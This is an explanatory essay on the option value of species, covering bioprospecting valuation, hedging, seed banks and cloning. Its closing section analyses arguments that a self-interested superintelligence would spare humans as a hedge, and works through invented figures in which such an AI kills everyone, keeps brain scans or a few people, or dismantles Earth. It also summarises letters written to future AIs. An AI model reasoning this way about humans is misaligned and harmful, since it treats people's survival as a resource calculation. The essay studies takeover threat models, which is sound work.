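The redundancy formula assumes a researcher has no idea where to begin. Rausser and Small (1999), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that hardly anyone searches like this. Plants cannot run from insects and often defend themselves with chemicals, so a fern that thrives among insects may interest a pesticide maker. Frogs have no shell to protect them but secrete toxins, and a drug company was trying to make a painkiller modelled on one from an Ecuadorian poison frog. Researchers found a drug against blood clots after screening the venom of only seventy snake species. Some firms begin with the plants that traditional healers use.

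Such clues are valuable even when the supply of other plants is unlimited. In an invented example, a company can test any number of ordinary plants at $500 each, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a drug worth $100 million. The company will eventually find the drug, after an average of 100,000 tests costing $50 million in total. A healer then points out a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it. Testing that plant first gives the company a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding the $50 million search, which is worth $50,000, or $49,500 after paying for the test.

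Rausser and Small call this kind of gain an information rent. If the drug were worth $200 million, the healer's plant would still be worth $49,500, because the company would have found the drug anyway. If each test cost $50 instead of $500, the plant would be worth only $4,950, because an ordinary search would cost less.

Rausser and Small then ranked eighteen regions by their density of endemic plants, those found nowhere else, and assumed that companies would test the land richest in these plants first. They estimated that the best sites were worth about $9,000 a hectare, enough to compete with some other uses of land. In the version published in 2000, the figure for western Ecuador was $9,177. They presented this as an illustration and said that the density of endemic plants might be a poor guide to where drugs are.

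### Where the difference comes from

Rausser and Small valued the land more than 400 times as highly as Simpson and colleagues did using the same data, a difference readers could reasonably attribute to clues. Costello and Ward tested this by keeping all of Rausser and Small's numbers and changing only the order of the search. A hectare in western Ecuador was worth $8,836 when the company tested sites in random order, and still $8,455 when it tested the least promising sites first.

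Almost all of the difference came from other assumptions, which Costello and Ward changed one at a time:

| Change from Simpson and colleagues to Rausser and Small | Effect on the value of a hectare |
|---|---|
| Count only the 39,605 plant species in the eighteen regions, not 250,000 worldwide | × 12.5 |
| Let the number of useful leads rise in proportion to area | × 4 |
| Raise the number of searches from 10.52 to 26.43 a year | × 2.5 |
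| Cut the cost of a test from $3,600 to about $914 per species | × 2.5 |
| Discount slightly differently, because of a coding error | × 1.1 |
| Let sites differ in quality | × 1.2 |
| Test the best sites first | × 1.04 |

The first change has the largest effect because it removes most of the substitutes. A search of 250,000 species fails about 5 percent of the time, but a search of 39,605 fails about 62 percent of the time, so one more species is much more likely to matter. Costello and Ward considered this change unrealistic, since a plant outside the eighteen regions might also contain the drug.

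Clues can still have value despite their experiment. In Rausser and Small's figures, about 93 percent of the best site's value comes from the chance that every other site fails, and the order of testing doesn't change that chance. In the healer's plant example, the company is sure to succeed eventually, so the whole value comes from finishing sooner. Costello and Ward also acknowledge that information could be worth a great deal if it let a company test only the best leads.

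Neither earlier study had justified its numbers, so Costello and Ward collected ranges from published research and from laboratories. Tests cost between $4,000 and $18,000 a species. Estimates of the chance that a plant leads to a commercial drug ran from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 1,000. Across all combinations of such values, a hectare in the richest region was worth $1.23 on average, and 95 percent of the results were below $1.69. The most favourable combination, which used the lowest success rate in the range, gave $300. The average rose to $14 when Costello and Ward grouped species by promise, with the best group more than fifty times as likely to succeed as the worst.

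Experience up to that time supported this conclusion. The drug company Merck invested less than $5 million in its celebrated agreement with Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute, which led to no major discovery. The institute had its first commercial success only in 2005, with an enzyme for processing cotton and a fluorescent protein that another company had developed.

These figures apply while most species survive. Costello and Ward calculated that if only the 150,371 known plants confined to the world's most species-rich regions remained, the average value of the best land would rise from $1.23 to $60 a hectare. With 62,500 species left, it would reach $700. A company would therefore have a strong incentive to save habitat only after most of the plants it might have tested were extinct.

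### Natural products and AI

Costello and Ward found published estimates that 14 to 40 percent of approved drugs come from natural sources, with about 25 percent typical. The chemists David Newman and Gordon Cragg later counted 1,881 drugs approved worldwide between 1981 and September 2019. About 4 percent were unaltered natural products, and another 19 percent were modified versions of them. These shares show that nature as a whole matters to medicine, but they are little help in estimating the value of the marginal species.

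AI has already changed the search for drugs both among synthetic compounds and in nature. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a machine-learning model to identify an antibiotic, halicin, among compounds that chemists had made for other purposes. In 2024 Célio Santos-Júnior and colleagues used machine learning to search the genetic sequences of microbes from around the world. They predicted more than 860,000 small proteins that might kill bacteria, made 100 of them, and found that 79 worked in the laboratory.

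In the models' terms, good artificial compounds are additional substitutes, so they lower the value of the next wild species. Cheaper testing reduces the premium for an unusually promising species, as it did for the healer's plant. Rausser and Small considered an earlier version of this question, about laboratories that make and test huge numbers of chemical variants. They thought this work would complement bioprospecting, because chemists usually start from a compound that already shows some activity, and nature can supply one.

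AI could also raise the value of wild species. In all these calculations, the value of a hectare is proportional to the number of searches, so if AI lets researchers look for treatments for ten times as many diseases, the land is worth ten times as much. Better predictions would also identify the few promising species. Researchers may get some of the benefit from stored genetic material without the living organism, but they cannot read the genes of a plant that disappeared before anyone collected it.

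### Substitutes when conditions change

The redundancy formula assumes that once one species supplies a drug, the others have no further use. Kassar and Lasserre (2002), in *Species Preservation and Biodiversity Value*, pointed out that the best source today may not be the best source later. The cancer drug taxol originally came from the Pacific yew, but by the time Rausser and Small wrote, the main source was a Himalayan relative that the formula would have treated as redundant.

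Kassar and Lasserre modelled a group of species that can all do the same job, though people use only one at a time. Each species' value rises and falls unpredictably, keeping a species costs money, and losing it is irreversible. They agreed with Simpson and colleagues that a perfect substitute adds nothing if people will always prefer the same species. If people may later prefer another, the spare species has value because it can replace the one in use.

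In this invented example, two plants yield the same medicine. Plant A is worth 10 this year and plant B is worth 8. Next year, each plant's value will rise or fall by half with equal probability, so A will be worth 15 or 5, and B will be worth 12 or 4. Someone who keeps both can then use whichever is worth more.

| How the two values move | Expected value with A only | Expected value with both | What B adds |
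|---|---|---|---|
| always together | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| independently | 10 | 11.75 | 1.75 |
| always in opposite directions | 10 | 13.5 | 3.5 |

Plant B is worth less than A on average, but it is worth keeping if their values change independently and its upkeep costs less than 1.75. If each value could change by only 10 percent, A would always be worth more and B would add nothing. In Kassar and Lasserre's two-species model, larger swings also raise the value of having both species, and a closer link between their values lowers it. They compare the spare species to a financial asset that does well when the rest of the market does badly.

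In their model, whether a species is worth its upkeep therefore depends on how far it lags behind the one in use and how likely it is to catch up, not on a fixed minimum value. They also find that each additional species still adds less than the one before, so their result weakens the redundancy argument but doesn't overturn it. For example, a hundred spare plants that would all fail in the same drought provide little more protection than one.

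*Optimal management of biodiversity preservation* extends the model to species that differ in growth, risk and upkeep. It uses prices to estimate how closely the values of some crops move together, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (exactly together). Wheat and rice scored 0.56, while cherries and Granny Smith apples scored −0.44, so each fruit gives a farmer some protection against a bad market for the other. The paper also considers people who dislike not knowing the probabilities, apart from any dislike of risk. They give extra weight to bad outcomes, such as the spare species never repaying its upkeep, so they abandon it sooner.

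### When nobody knows the odds

Nobody knows *p* for an undiscovered plant, but the $74 limit in the redundancy formula applies at every value of *p*. The limit would fail if the payoff were far larger than anyone had assumed, or if the species had a use with few substitutes.

Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, argued that it was impossible to tell in advance which species society could safely lose. Some American states had paid bounties on horseshoe crabs as pests before medical researchers found them useful for detecting bacterial toxins. Chemists had by then screened only about 2 percent of flowering plants for alkaloids, a group of compounds that includes morphine and quinine. Needs change as well as knowledge, and someone listing useful species a century earlier would not have known about cars or nuclear energy.

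The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup had proposed the safe minimum standard of conservation as a rule for such cases in 1952. For a species, this means keeping enough individuals and habitat for it to survive. Bishop explained the rule with the minimax principle from game theory, which is to choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. The principle uses no probabilities, so it seems well suited to a plant that nobody knows anything about.

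Suppose that preserving a plant costs $10 million, and that the plant would cure a disease that might appear. Without the plant, the disease would do $100 million of harm.

| Losses if the disease is uncertain | Disease never appears | Disease appears | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the plant | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Let it die out | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The minimax rule favours preservation to avoid the worst loss, much as a homeowner might buy fire insurance. But Bishop noted that the rule is extremely cautious. If the largest possible loss from extinction were $300 million, the rule would require society to pay up to $299,999,999 to prevent it, however unlikely the loss. The rule also assumes that people can list the possible results and put a value on each, which Bishop had argued they cannot do.

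In *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard* (1991), Ready and Bishop found a more basic problem. The choice about an endangered species can be modelled as either of two equally plausible games, and the minimax rule favours preservation in one and extinction in the other. The same invented numbers produce this reversal if we assume that the disease is already present and we don't know whether the plant contains a cure.

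| Losses if the cure is uncertain | Plant contains no cure | Plant contains a cure | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the plant | 110 | 10 | 110 |
| Let it die out | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the plant proves useless, society bears both the disease and the cost of preservation. The largest possible loss is therefore 110 with preservation and 100 with extinction, so the minimax rule favors extinction. The same reasoning would rule out any medical research that costs money and might fail. Ready and Bishop concluded that the safe minimum standard is intuitively appealing but that game theory cannot justify it.

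Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, disagreed and argued that game theory can give the standard a consistent justification. One way to remove the contradiction in the example is to compare regrets, meaning how much worse each choice turns out than the best choice for what actually happened. In both games, the maximum regret is 10 for preserving the plant, which is what it cost, and 90 for letting it die out, so choosing the smaller maximum regret favours preservation. But this rule also ignores probabilities. Someone following it would pay up to 50 to preserve the plant even if the chance of needing it were one in a billion.

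In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, Bishop (1978) recommended a version of the standard that relies less on game theory. Under this version, society should avoid extinction unless the social costs are unacceptably large. What counts as unacceptable depends on how much people alive now should give up for later generations, which Bishop left to political judgment. In practice, the standard shifts the burden of proof. Someone who wants to dam a valley has to show that sparing it costs too much, and nobody has to show that a threatened plant there is useful.

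Bishop applied this to the California condor, a vulture then down to about fifty birds. Saving it meant giving up benefits of about $3 million a year, mostly from oil under its main nesting area. Bishop did not try to estimate what the bird might be worth in future. He put the cost at perhaps 1 percent of what Americans spent on chewing gum and called it a small sacrifice.

The same argument is harder to make for every species. The United States then listed 188 kinds of mammals, birds and reptiles as threatened, and protecting them all at $3 million each would have cost more than $560 million a year. Bishop expected most to cost much less, since few live above an oil field. But there may be millions of undiscovered species, most of them in tropical forests where poor people need land for food and fuel. If a government cannot afford to protect every species, it has to choose among them, and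 to do so it again needs some estimate of how likely each one is to be useful.

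## Seed banks, frozen cells and the revival of lost species

A government that cannot protect every habitat may still be able to keep part of a species elsewhere. Botanists can collect seed before a valley floods, and zoos can freeze an animal's cells. In Fisher and Krutilla's comparison with a machine, stored material preserves some of the plans, so flooding the habitat may not be completely irreversible. How much this weakens the case for waiting depends on which uses of the species the stored material keeps possible and how cheaply and reliably people can get the species back.

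### What has to survive

A chemist who wants one protein may need only the gene for it, while a breeder who wants a perennial crop needs living plants.

| What people keep | What they can still do later | What they may lose |
|---|---|---|
| A wild population | Study or use the species in any way, including ways nobody has thought of | Nothing at first, though the population may still decline |
| A captive or garden population | Study and breed whole organisms | Wild behaviour, genetic variety, the species' role in its habitat |
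| Seed | Grow plants, breed them and extract compounds | Fungi and insects that lived with the plant |
| Frozen cells | Read the genes, grow more cells, sometimes clone an animal | Learned behaviour, gut microbes, the mother and her eggs |
| A genome sequence | Search for genes, make single proteins, copy a gene into a relative | The organism itself |

Even healthy captive animals and viable stored seeds can lack the property that made their species useful. Poison frogs get their toxins from the mites and ants they eat in the wild, so frogs raised on ordinary feed are harmless, and a chemist who had only those frogs would have no toxins to study. Locoweed, a plant that sickens cattle, gets its poison from a fungus living inside it. If the fungus died in storage, the seed would grow into plants without the poison.

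Frozen cells also do not preserve what a young animal would have learned from its parents. Novak, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning*, note that this matters less for fish and amphibians, which develop by instinct without parental care. Frozen cells do not preserve habitat either. Prairie dogs make up 90 percent of the diet of the black-footed ferret, a North American predator, and The Colorado Sun reports that ferret numbers collapsed as farming and development wiped out prairie dogs. Stored ferret cells do not bring back the prairie dogs or stop the plague and distemper that still kill ferrets in the wild.

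Quasi-option value comes largely from uses that people have not discovered yet, so nobody can be sure which parts of a species to store.

### What a way back is worth

In the valley example, flooding at once is worth 50 and waiting is worth 58, in millions of dollars. Suppose now that the government can undo the flooding at a cost of *k*, which covers draining the reservoir and re-establishing the plant. It will do so only if the plant proves useful and 100 − *k* is more than the 40 it would get from the dam. Flooding at once is then worth

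10 + 0.3 × max(100 − *k*, 40) + 0.7 × 40

| Restoration cost *k* | Flood at once | Wait | Correction for learning | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 58 | 0 | flood |
| 30 | 59 | 58 | 9 | flood |
| 50 | 53 | 58 | 15 | wait |
| 60 or more | 50 | 58 | 18 | wait |

The two choices are equally good when *k* is about 33. Above 60, the government would never pay for restoration, so it makes no difference whether restoration is very expensive or impossible.

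The correction in the table, as in Fisher and Hanemann's polluted lake example, is the value of later information if the government waits minus its value if the government builds. At a restoration cost of 30, the chemists' report is worth 9 even after the flood, because the government can use it to decide whether to drain the reservoir. This lowers the shadow tax on the dam from 18 to 9, which is less than the early gain of 10, so with restoration this cheap, building now is better than waiting.

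Whether to flood at once also depends on how likely restoration is to succeed. Suppose the government pays *k* whether or not the attempt succeeds, and keeps the dam running if it fails. If *k* is 30, restoration would have to succeed about 94 percent of the time before flooding at once became the better choice. Even if the attempt cost nothing, it would have to succeed more than 44 percent of the time.

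These figures assume that the plant could grow again only if its valley were restored. If growers could raise it in greenhouses from stored seed, the government could have both the medicine and the dam. Flooding at once would then be better, provided the method was reliable and growing the plant elsewhere cost less than about 73. A seed collection may be nearly as good as the valley for supplying a medicine, but it does much less for people who value the valley itself.

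*Irreversibility and Restoration in Natural Resource Development* (Zhao and Zilberman, 1999) extended real option theory to projects that may need costly restoration, and showed that the degree of irreversibility then becomes a choice instead of a fixed constraint. In the valley, collecting seed before the flood might reduce *k* from more than 60 to 30. This raises the value of flooding at once from 50 to 59, but the government could already get 58 by waiting, so it should pay no more than 1 for the seed collection. If the early gain from the dam were 25, the government would build at once in any case and the same collection would be worth 9, so storage is worth most for habitats that people will destroy anyway.

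### How long seed lasts

Seed that tolerates drying can survive for decades in a freezer. Walters, Heineman and colleagues (2026), in *Aging and longevity in decades‐old genebanked seeds from U.S. endangered plant species*, tested seed from more than 100 rare American species after an average of 28 years in storage, mostly at −18°C. They compared it with seed recently gathered from the same wild populations or grown from their offspring. On average, 50 percent of the stored seed germinated, against 67 percent of the fresh seed. Stored seed from about a quarter of the species showed no sign of ageing, while seed from others had declined severely.

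A batch in which half the seeds are alive can still bring a species back if the batch is large enough. But *Challenges for Ex Situ Conservation of Wild Bananas* found that only 19 percent of wild banana seeds from Papua New Guinea germinated after storage, even excluding empty seeds. Seeds can also fail for reasons other than storage. *Assessing the viability of genebanked seeds from rare, wild plants*, a companion to the American study, found that germination was low mainly because some seeds never had an embryo.

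The review *Long-Term Storage and Longevity of Orthodox Seeds* estimates that seed collections kept under recommended conditions lose 0.2 to 0.3 percent of their germination a year, or 6 to 8 percentage points in 28 years, and much more if staff freeze the seed damp.

Seed banks also have to keep testing their seed. Standards from 1994 recommended testing seed in long-term storage every ten years, according to *Advances in seed conservation of wild plant species*. Each test uses up seed, typically 75 seeds in the American study, and a small collection from a very rare plant may not have that many to spare.

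Kew's Millennium Seed Bank considers action when a collection's viability falls to 75 percent of its starting level. *Plant Diversity Conservation Challenges and Prospects* reports that the bank would then prefer to ask the country of origin for fresh seed. If a reservoir has flooded the plant's only site, there is no fresh seed to collect. The bank would have to grow new seed from the old, which would work only if it had noticed the decline in time. It does not yet have enough test results to predict the lifespan of many of its collections made since 2000.

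### Cloning from frozen cells

To clone an animal, researchers remove the nucleus from an egg, replace it with the nucleus of a stored cell, and transfer the resulting embryo to a surrogate mother. If the species is extinct, the egg and the mother have to come from a living relative.

Researchers first cloned an extinct animal in 2003, using skin cells kept from the last bucardo, or Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat that died out in 2000. *Production of Cloned Bighorn Sheep Embryos* describes how they fused these cells with the eggs of domestic goats and placed the embryos in Spanish ibex and hybrid females. The one kid born had a deformed lung and died after seven minutes, as *De-Extinction* recounts. Even a healthy kid would not have restored the bucardo, because the last animal was female and its cells could produce only females.

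Cloning has since worked better for species that still exist. Until recently, every living black-footed ferret descended from the same seven animals. Researchers then cloned Willa, a ferret who had left no descendants and whose tissue they had frozen in 1988. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that her clone Antonia gave birth to three kits in 2024, two of which survived. Novak and colleagues count Willa as an eighth founder of the population. WyoFile reported that there were no plans at the time to release cloned ferrets into the wild. *Endangered Przewalski’s Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* describes two horses, cloned from a single stallion's cells frozen in 1980, that may similarly broaden the ancestry of a species descended from 12 animals.

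The cloned ferrets are good evidence that frozen cells remain usable after more than thirty years, but weaker evidence that an extinct species could be revived. Antonia had a living male of her own species to mate with, and her keepers knew how to raise ferrets.

Novak and colleagues, several of whom work for Revive & Restore, an organisation that promotes conservation cloning, compiled the cloning record for all species. On average, from under 1 percent to 3 percent of transferred embryos lead to a live birth. Conservation projects had produced only 38 adult clones, from ten species and subspecies, and researchers had failed to produce live young from another 14. When Novak and colleagues asked scientists why projects had ended, most blamed a shortage of money and other resources rather than biology. In cattle cloning, which has far more money, experiments with better methods raised the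 success rate from 7 to almost 24 percent.

A low success rate per embryo can leave revival possible but expensive. If each embryo has an independent 2 percent chance, 100 embryos give an 87 percent chance of at least one birth. But a lasting population needs many unrelated founders, and 50 births would take about 2,500 embryos and enough surrogate mothers to carry them. The chances also may not be independent. In one project on the gaur, a wild ox, success rates ranged from 0 to 11 percent depending on the cells and how researchers treated them.

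Some animals cannot yet be revived from frozen cells. Cloning with another species' egg has worked in mammals only when the two species diverged less than about 6.5 million years ago, so a species without close relatives may have no suitable egg donor. Researchers have produced healthy adult frogs from tadpole cells but not yet from adult cells, so frozen adult tissue alone cannot bring back a frog species until someone develops a new method.

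### Animals edited to resemble a lost species

The dire wolf, a large predator, died out about 10,000 years ago and left no living cells. In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought the species back. Its scientists had compared DNA from dire wolf remains with that of gray wolves, made 20 changes to 14 genes in gray wolf cells, and cloned the edited cells using dog eggs and surrogate dogs. *Engineered proxies and the illusion of de-extinction* reports two live births from 45 embryos.

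Many scientists answered that the pups were gray wolves with a few altered genes. *De-extinction and the risk of moral hazard* (Lean, Latham and colleagues, 2025) reports a consensus that editing a relative does not recreate the extinct species, though the new animal may fill a similar ecological role. Clones are more disputed. Guidelines from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) class them as proxies too, because their genes may be switched on and off differently. *De-Extinction* argues that a clone is a faithful replica, and that by the IUCN's standard captive breeding would also have replaced the species it was meant to save.

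What Colossal's animals are called matters less to a later user than which genes they carry. Gene editors can copy only the traits they have already identified, but much of the reason to keep an unstudied species is that it may have traits nobody has noticed. If dire wolves had a useful protein that gray wolves lack, Colossal's animals would have it only if the company happened to choose that gene. A complete genome sequence would let researchers add the gene later, but they would first have to work out what it did without a living dire wolf to study.

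Efforts to revive lost species had modest results in 2026. On December 1 Colossal announced two more "dire wolf" pups, bringing the total to five. All five carry DNA from only two gray wolves, according to National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals* (2026). Both donors were male, and the one pup that looks female has no working ovaries, so the five cannot breed with one another. The company wants DNA from 50 wolves and intends to keep the animals on reserves. It has also postponed its first project, the woolly mammoth. Kluger (2026), in *The Woolly Mammoth’s Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected*, reports that the company once aimed for a pregnancy by 2027 and now expects a mammoth in the 2030s.

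### The cost and custody of cell banks

Storing cells is cheap compared with protecting land. In June 2026 Colossal and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service announced a plan to store samples from the more than 2,300 animals and plants listed under the Endangered Species Act. Colossal's chief executive, Ben Lamm, told Zimmer and Einhorn (2026) of The New York Times that the company would invest tens of millions of dollars. If the total were $50 million, that would be about $22,000 a species, whereas Bishop put the cost of protecting the condor at $3 million a year in the 1970s. But that money would cover only the samples, and bringing an animal back would also mean paying for cloning, breeding and a habitat.

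Frozen material can save more when it is used alongside a living population. Novak and colleagues cite a model of a breeding programme for the threatened Oregon spotted frog. With ordinary breeding, keeping 90 percent of the founders' genetic variety for a century would take 1,826 frogs and cost $537 million. Regularly using frozen sperm from the founders would reduce this to 58 frogs and $21 million.

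A sample is useful only if people can access it when they need it. The American agreement lasts five years and either side can end it, after which Colossal would keep whatever it had collected with its own money, equipment or staff. Oliver Ryder, whose colleagues at San Diego's Frozen Zoo have stored cells for about 50 years, told Zimmer and Einhorn that relying on a young for-profit company seemed a bit of a risk. Lamm replied that a company with enough capital was more likely to preserve samples for the long term. The company plans to keep duplicates at several sites and publish the genomes free of charge, but according to Phelan (2026), in *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup*, it has not explained whether it will seek to make money from the frozen material. The government has committed no federal funds, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Department of the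 Interior Announces New Partnership to Advance Conservation* (2026).

### Whether the promise of revival weakens protection

Many conservation biologists fear that people will protect species less if they believe that extinction is reversible. This is moral hazard, in which people take more risks because they expect not to bear the consequences. Lean and colleagues recount that, within two days of the dire wolf announcement, US interior secretary Doug Burgum used it to argue for weaker environmental laws and invited people to "pick your favorite species and call up Colossal".

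Lean and colleagues tested whether the prospect of revival makes people more willing to accept extinction. They asked 363 Americans to read about a large building project that would wipe out either a frog or a mouse. Some participants read that the developer would make up for the loss by reviving the species later, and others that it would pay for other conservation. Those who read about revival were no more willing to accept the extinction than the others. Within the revival group, however, the people who most believed that revival would work were also the most willing to accept extinction. This belief may not have caused their willingness, since people who already favoured the project may have found it convenient to believe in revival. An online survey is also limited evidence of how a minister would decide whether to approve a mine.

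Colossal replies that its work adds to habitat protection and does not replace it. Its charitable foundation's $4 million conservation partnership with an IUCN commission, announced in Colossal Biosciences' *IUCN Species Survival Commission and Colossal Foundation Launch $4 Million Partnership* (2026), is some evidence of this, but the company cannot control how governments use its announcements. Novak and colleagues also treat cloning as an aid to living populations. They advise starting captive breeding before a species becomes critically endangered, because founders taken from a large population carry more of its genetic variety.

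If revival were cheap and reliable, protecting a habitat less would be partly reasonable, as it is in the valley when *k* is 30. But it is dangerous to assume that revival is cheap and reliable when it is not. A government that floods the valley expecting to restore it for 30, and then finds that it cannot, gets 50 on average, 8 less than if it had waited. A government that makes the opposite mistake, and waits because it wrongly thinks the flood would be permanent, gets 58 instead of 59.

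## The argument that a superintelligence would keep humans as a hedge

Several writers have argued for sparing humanity on grounds similar to those Arrow, Fisher and Henry gave for sparing wild land. In their argument, the decision-maker is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, and humans are the species whose usefulness is uncertain. The AI is self-interested, meaning that it values humans only for their usefulness to it. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) defines a misaligned AI in the same way.

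The standard example is an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would be willing to kill everyone for the materials and energy they use. But if it did, it might later discover that humans could have helped it make paperclips, and it could not easily bring them back. It might therefore keep humans as a hedge, much as the government keeps the valley in case the plant proves useful.

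### The letters to future AIs

Most of these writers addressed the AI directly, hoping it would read their arguments while it was still developing. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2017) offered about forty arguments, including that living humans are worth more to an AI than the atoms in their bodies. A longer version, Turchin (2021), develops the point about irreversibility. It argues that an AI's picture of the world will change as it learns, so the AI may come to need humans, and killing them has "an unknown opportunity cost". Turchin advises the AI to postpone every irreversible act until it has finished improving itself and explored the whole universe.

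In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published a similar letter that cited Turchin and included option value among its arguments. Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter and kept its main reasoning, which is that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, so keeping its options open today should have a high expected value. Chakrabarti widened the argument from humanity to the whole living environment that supports it. He also suggested that humans, as an actual case of an intelligent species produced by evolution, might help an AI understand others it meets.

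The letters include other arguments, such as that the AI may be in a simulation that tests how it treats humans, or that aliens may judge its conduct. Those depend on someone else rewarding or punishing the AI, while the hedge argument depends only on the AI's own interests and its ignorance of what it will want later.

A reader of Turchin's first version objected that an AI should discount arguments from people whose lives depend on the conclusion. Turchin replied that an interested party may also search harder for good arguments, and that the AI should judge the arguments on their merits. An AI can check logic no matter who wrote it, so the objection is stronger against estimates that nobody can check, such as Turchin's claim that humans are worth at least 1 percent of all the resources an AI will ever have.

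### How well the case fits the model

Turchin relies on the same asymmetry as the Arrow–Fisher–Henry model. An AI that spares humans can still kill them later, but one that kills them has lost the choice. He adds that killing them removes half of the AI's options. However, the number of options matters less than he implies, because an option the AI would never use is worth nothing to it.

Killing humans may also be less final than the extinction of an unstudied plant. Turchin recommends that an AI determined to kill everyone first freeze or scan their brains, so that it can restore them if it finds a use for them. Miller and colleagues likewise asked the AI to compare the resources needed to keep humans alive with those needed to kill and later revive them. For a self-interested AI, that comparison could easily favor killing us. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI has a one-in-a-million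 chance of ever needing humans and that restoring them would take a billionth of its resources. The expected use of resources for restoration is one part in a million billion. Unless keeping people alive took even less than that, the AI would do better to store the brains or scans and kill everyone. Chakrabarti notes that revived humans would be less inclined to trust the AI, but that matters to the AI only if it needs their trust.

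An AI early in its development probably also meets the model's conditions of uncertainty and later learning. An AI that has already worked out everything it could do with humans no longer meets them, so it has no reason to wait.

Learning must also be passive, meaning that the AI learns as much by sparing humans as by using what they occupy. This is less certain than it was for the plant. If the AI needed the Earth's matter and energy to build most of its computers, sparing humans would slow the learning that is supposed to make waiting worthwhile. The condition would hold if the AI could build them elsewhere just as quickly.

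Finally, the argument requires that the AI still be able to use those resources later. Humans might be able to stop an AI, at least for a while, whereas the plant in the valley example could not stop the government from building the dam.

### The test

All the quantities can be shares of the AI's total resources. Let *p* be the chance that the AI finds a use for humans, and let *g* be what it gains in that case, after paying for their upkeep from then on. Let *c* be the full cost of keeping them until it knows. An AI that keeps humans gives up *c* in return for a chance *p* of gaining *g*. If it is risk-neutral, it should keep them when

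*p* × *g* > *c*

Only gains that the AI could not get more easily without humans count towards *g*. Turchin writes a similar condition with more terms. He adds up what the AI might gain from the simulation's owners, from other uses of humans and from a supposed bargain with its creators, then subtracts what it would gain from eliminating human threats and from using people's atoms and habitat. He argues that the total will always be positive, because an AI that spreads through space needs the Earth less and less. But humans may also become less useful to the AI, and he gives no reason why their usefulness should shrink more slowly than its need for the Earth.

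The test is easier to pass if the AI expects to learn whether it has a use for humans, because it can stop spending resources on them if it finds none. Suppose, using invented figures, that sparing humans takes one billionth of the AI's resources until it learns the answer and another four billionths afterwards. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a use worth 3,000 billionths, or three billionths on average. An AI that expected to learn nothing would have to commit five billionths for an average gain of three, so it would kill everyone immediately. An AI that expected to learn would spend one billionth first and the other four only if it found a use, so it would wait. But in 999 cases out of 1,000 it would find no use, and the argument would then give it no reason to spare humans.

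### The price of sunlight and living space

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. It would have to leave a gap in the sphere for sunlight to reach the Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) estimates that the Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output.

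An AI gives something up by leaving the Earth its sunlight only if it would otherwise use that light. An AI content with a few gigawatts would lose nothing by leaving the Earth alone. Yudkowsky doubts that developers will stop at such AIs, because persistence helps a system solve hard problems and companies earn more from systems that solve them. He adds that even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a more ambitious one to do its work. This makes it likely that some AI will want the sunlight, though not that every AI will.

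People could also live on much less than the Earth's sunlight. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing people's food and keeping them warm would take more energy.

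Turchin instead estimated how much material an AI would need to house people. He assumed space stations weighing 10 tons per person, or about 100 billion tons for everyone, which is less than one part in 100 billion of the easily reachable solid material in the inner solar system. By his figures, the International Space Station weighs about 50 tons for each of its six crew members. At that weight the share would still be about one part in 30 billion, though the station depends on supplies from the ground.

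| What the AI leaves to humans | Share given up | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for eight billion human bodies | 1 in 480 trillion | the Sun's output |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1 in 2.2 billion | the Sun's output |
| Space stations for everyone | less than 1 in 100 billion | accessible solid material in the inner solar system |
| The whole Earth | about half | accessible solid material in the inner solar system |

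The last row is far larger than the others because the Earth contains about half of that material. Turchin says keeping the planet intact would require a young AI to give up more resources than any other way of preserving humanity. He hopes that asteroids would be easier to mine than the Earth, because the Earth's gravity is strong, and that the AI might value a rare kind of planet for the information it contains. Otherwise the AI might preserve people but dismantle the Earth.

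A superintelligence might also keep very few people. Turchin estimates that a base for a small group would weigh a few thousand tons at most, and a digital record of humanity only milligrams. A self-interested AI would apply the test to each additional person. If a thousand people preserved every use that humans might have, the other eight billion would add nothing to *p* × *g* but would still use resources. The hedge argument therefore supports the survival of the species more strongly than the survival of the people now alive.

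Leaving a gap in the Dyson sphere would also take some engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth, so a gap would not naturally stay between the Earth and the Sun. The collectors would also give off heat, which could cook the Earth unless the AI directed it elsewhere. The AI could probably solve these problems, but doing so would add to *c*.

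### The price of delay

An AI would begin on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could use the oceans to cool its computers and Earth's matter to build probes to send to other stars. Getting these resources elsewhere would take time, and while it did so, the expansion of the universe would carry more galaxies permanently out of reach.

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that living things contain energy. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. He argues that an indifferent AI can take both this energy and the Sun's. If his figure held for the whole surface of the Earth, the AI would make a one-time gain equal to about ten days of the planet's sunlight. That gain would be small unless the AI had few other sources of power at the time.

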